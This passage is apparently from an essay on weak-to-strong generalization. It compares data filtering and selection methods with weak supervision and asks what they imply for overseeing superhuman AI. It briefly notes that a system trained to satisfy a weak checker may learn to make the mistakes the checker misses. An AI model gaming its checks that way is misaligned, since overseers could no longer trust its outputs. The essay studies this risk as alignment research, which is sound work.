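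The method they finally propose keeps every pair and gives each one a weight:

weight = 2 × [1 / (1 + e^(−difference)) − 0.5]

A pair with equal scores gets a weight of 0, a difference of 1 gives 0.46, and a difference of 3 gives 0.91. The method is weak-to-strong supervision in the full sense, because a weak model supplies the labels and the strong model trains on them. Choosing which labels to trust makes the supervision more accurate. Filtering web pages may not be weak-to-strong supervision, because the small model supplies no labels.

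*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses the strong model as the selector instead. The student estimates the probability that it can answer a question correctly. It trains on its own answer when the estimate is high, and otherwise on the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. With a 1.8B supervisor and a 14B student, this raised the share of the performance gap recovered on BoolQ from 18% to 41%. The stronger model decides when to use the weak labels, so this result is not evidence that weak models make good selectors. The student also needs correct labels from other datasets to learn which questions it can answer.

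Zhou and colleagues found that students did best when trained only on the correct weak labels, and worse as the researchers added wrong ones back. In practice nobody knows which labels are correct, so the researchers trained a reward model, which scores answers, to pick out labels that seem correct and differ from what the student would have produced. This helped, but it moves the problem of weak judgement from the labeller to the reward model.

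A method in *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) is closer to the capability claim because it uses a weak model without using its labels. It trains on existing correct answers and chooses examples by entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. If H is a model's average entropy on an example, then the probability of choosing the example is proportional to

α × max(0, H_weak − H_strong) + β × H_strong + γ × max(0, H_strong − H_weak)

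where α, β and γ are adjustable weights. Suppose all three are 1. An example on which both models have an entropy of 0.2 scores 0.2. One with a strong-model entropy of 1.5 and a weak-model entropy of 0.9 scores 2.1, so the method picks it about ten times as often. The aim is to find examples where the weak model's mistakes can help correct the strong one. The weak model therefore contributes its weakness as much as its judgement, and the strong model has to take part in the scoring.

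### Qualities the selector cannot detect

The two kinds of weak supervision also differ when the weak model can't detect what matters. In Oh and colleagues' theory, a student can learn to recognise tails even though its supervisor can't. A selector can have a similar effect if something it detects tends to occur alongside something it doesn't.

Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of neat and untidy proofs, and 80% of the neat ones are correct but only 40% of the untidy ones. A selector that can recognise only neatness raises the share of correct proofs from 60% to 80% by keeping the neat ones. A learner that can follow the proofs can then pick up sound reasoning that the selector never detected. This is perhaps the best argument for relating this kind of selection to weak-to-strong generalization, because in both cases a strong model learns more than the weak one could recognise.

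The benefit disappears if neatness and correctness are unrelated. The selector then keeps a set in which 60% of the proofs are correct, the same as in the pool, so the learner is no better off than with a random sample. If people who write faulty proofs take more care to make them neat, selection makes the data worse. Using a weak labeller carries the same risk, as the experiments with rule-based mistakes showed.

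### Implications for overseeing stronger systems

Decades of successful data filtering provide little support for the hope that weak supervisors can guide much stronger systems. This record would support that hope if data selection met all five premises, but the usual kind of selection doesn't rely on weak answers or on a student overcoming them. A filter works because the pool already contains good text written by people or strong models. For a task that no person can do, the pool may contain no correct examples.

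Supervisors of a superhuman system would probably have to judge the system's own outputs. The closest task in the original experiment was predicting which ChatGPT response people prefer. Weak-to-strong generalization worked worst on that task, recovering about a tenth of the gap. Burns and colleagues conclude that training on human ratings will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

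Selection could still help if a system produces many answers and a weak checker only has to discard the bad ones. Judging an answer is often easier than writing one, and Feng and colleagues found that even a checker that let through about half of the wrong answers could improve a model. But their checkers' error rates were fixed. Training a system to satisfy a checker may teach it to make the mistakes that the checker misses. Burns and colleagues leave to future work whether weakly supervised judges stay accurate when systems are trained to satisfy them.

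Data selection counts as weak-to-strong generalization under the textbook's broad definition, but this hardly changes the implication for oversight. The evidence would show that weak supervisors can help a strong learner by choosing among existing good examples, but would still provide little information about supervising work that has no good examples to choose from. Weak selectors may be more useful for safety in keeping dangerous material out of a model's training data, as O'Brien and colleagues' filter does for biological threats. This requires detecting a dangerous subject in text, which is much easier than judging a superhuman system's answers.

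### Capability gains from oversight research

The claim also matters because, if modern data filters were applications of weak-to-strong generalization, they would be a large and commercially important example of research into overseeing AI systems speeding up the development of more capable ones. But the history doesn't support the claim. GPT-3's developers filtered its training data in 2020, and Li and colleagues had introduced the IFD score by August 2023, four months before Burns and colleagues published their work. Superfiltering took some of its vocabulary from oversight research, but its scoring method came from earlier work on data selection.

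The evidence of a spillover is better where a later project uses weak supervision itself. *Optimizing Language Model's Reasoning Abilities with Weak Supervision* (2024) cites Burns and colleagues and describes its own work as "following this trend". To improve a model's reasoning, it fine-tunes the model on a small set of labelled examples, then trains it repeatedly on unlabelled ones. Zhou and colleagues present their work as a contribution to aligning superhuman models, but they measure success with tests such as GSM8K, which are also standard measures of capability. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence* also has a commercial aim, to reduce the cost of human annotation.

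Burns and colleagues expected their methods to be useful before superhuman systems exist, because cheaper or weaker supervision would make current models easier to align. In their account, drawing out abilities a model already has doesn't create new ones, but users get a more capable product either way. The distinction therefore gives limited reassurance to anyone worried that alignment methods will also make models more capable.

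None of these examples shows how much faster capabilities have advanced as a result. Some of the methods would probably have appeared anyway, since learning from unreliable labels was an established field long before 2023. Ideas have also moved in the other direction. Burns and colleagues say that their confidence term, which produced their best results on language tasks, is closely related to a 2004 technique for training ordinary classifiers on partly labeled data.
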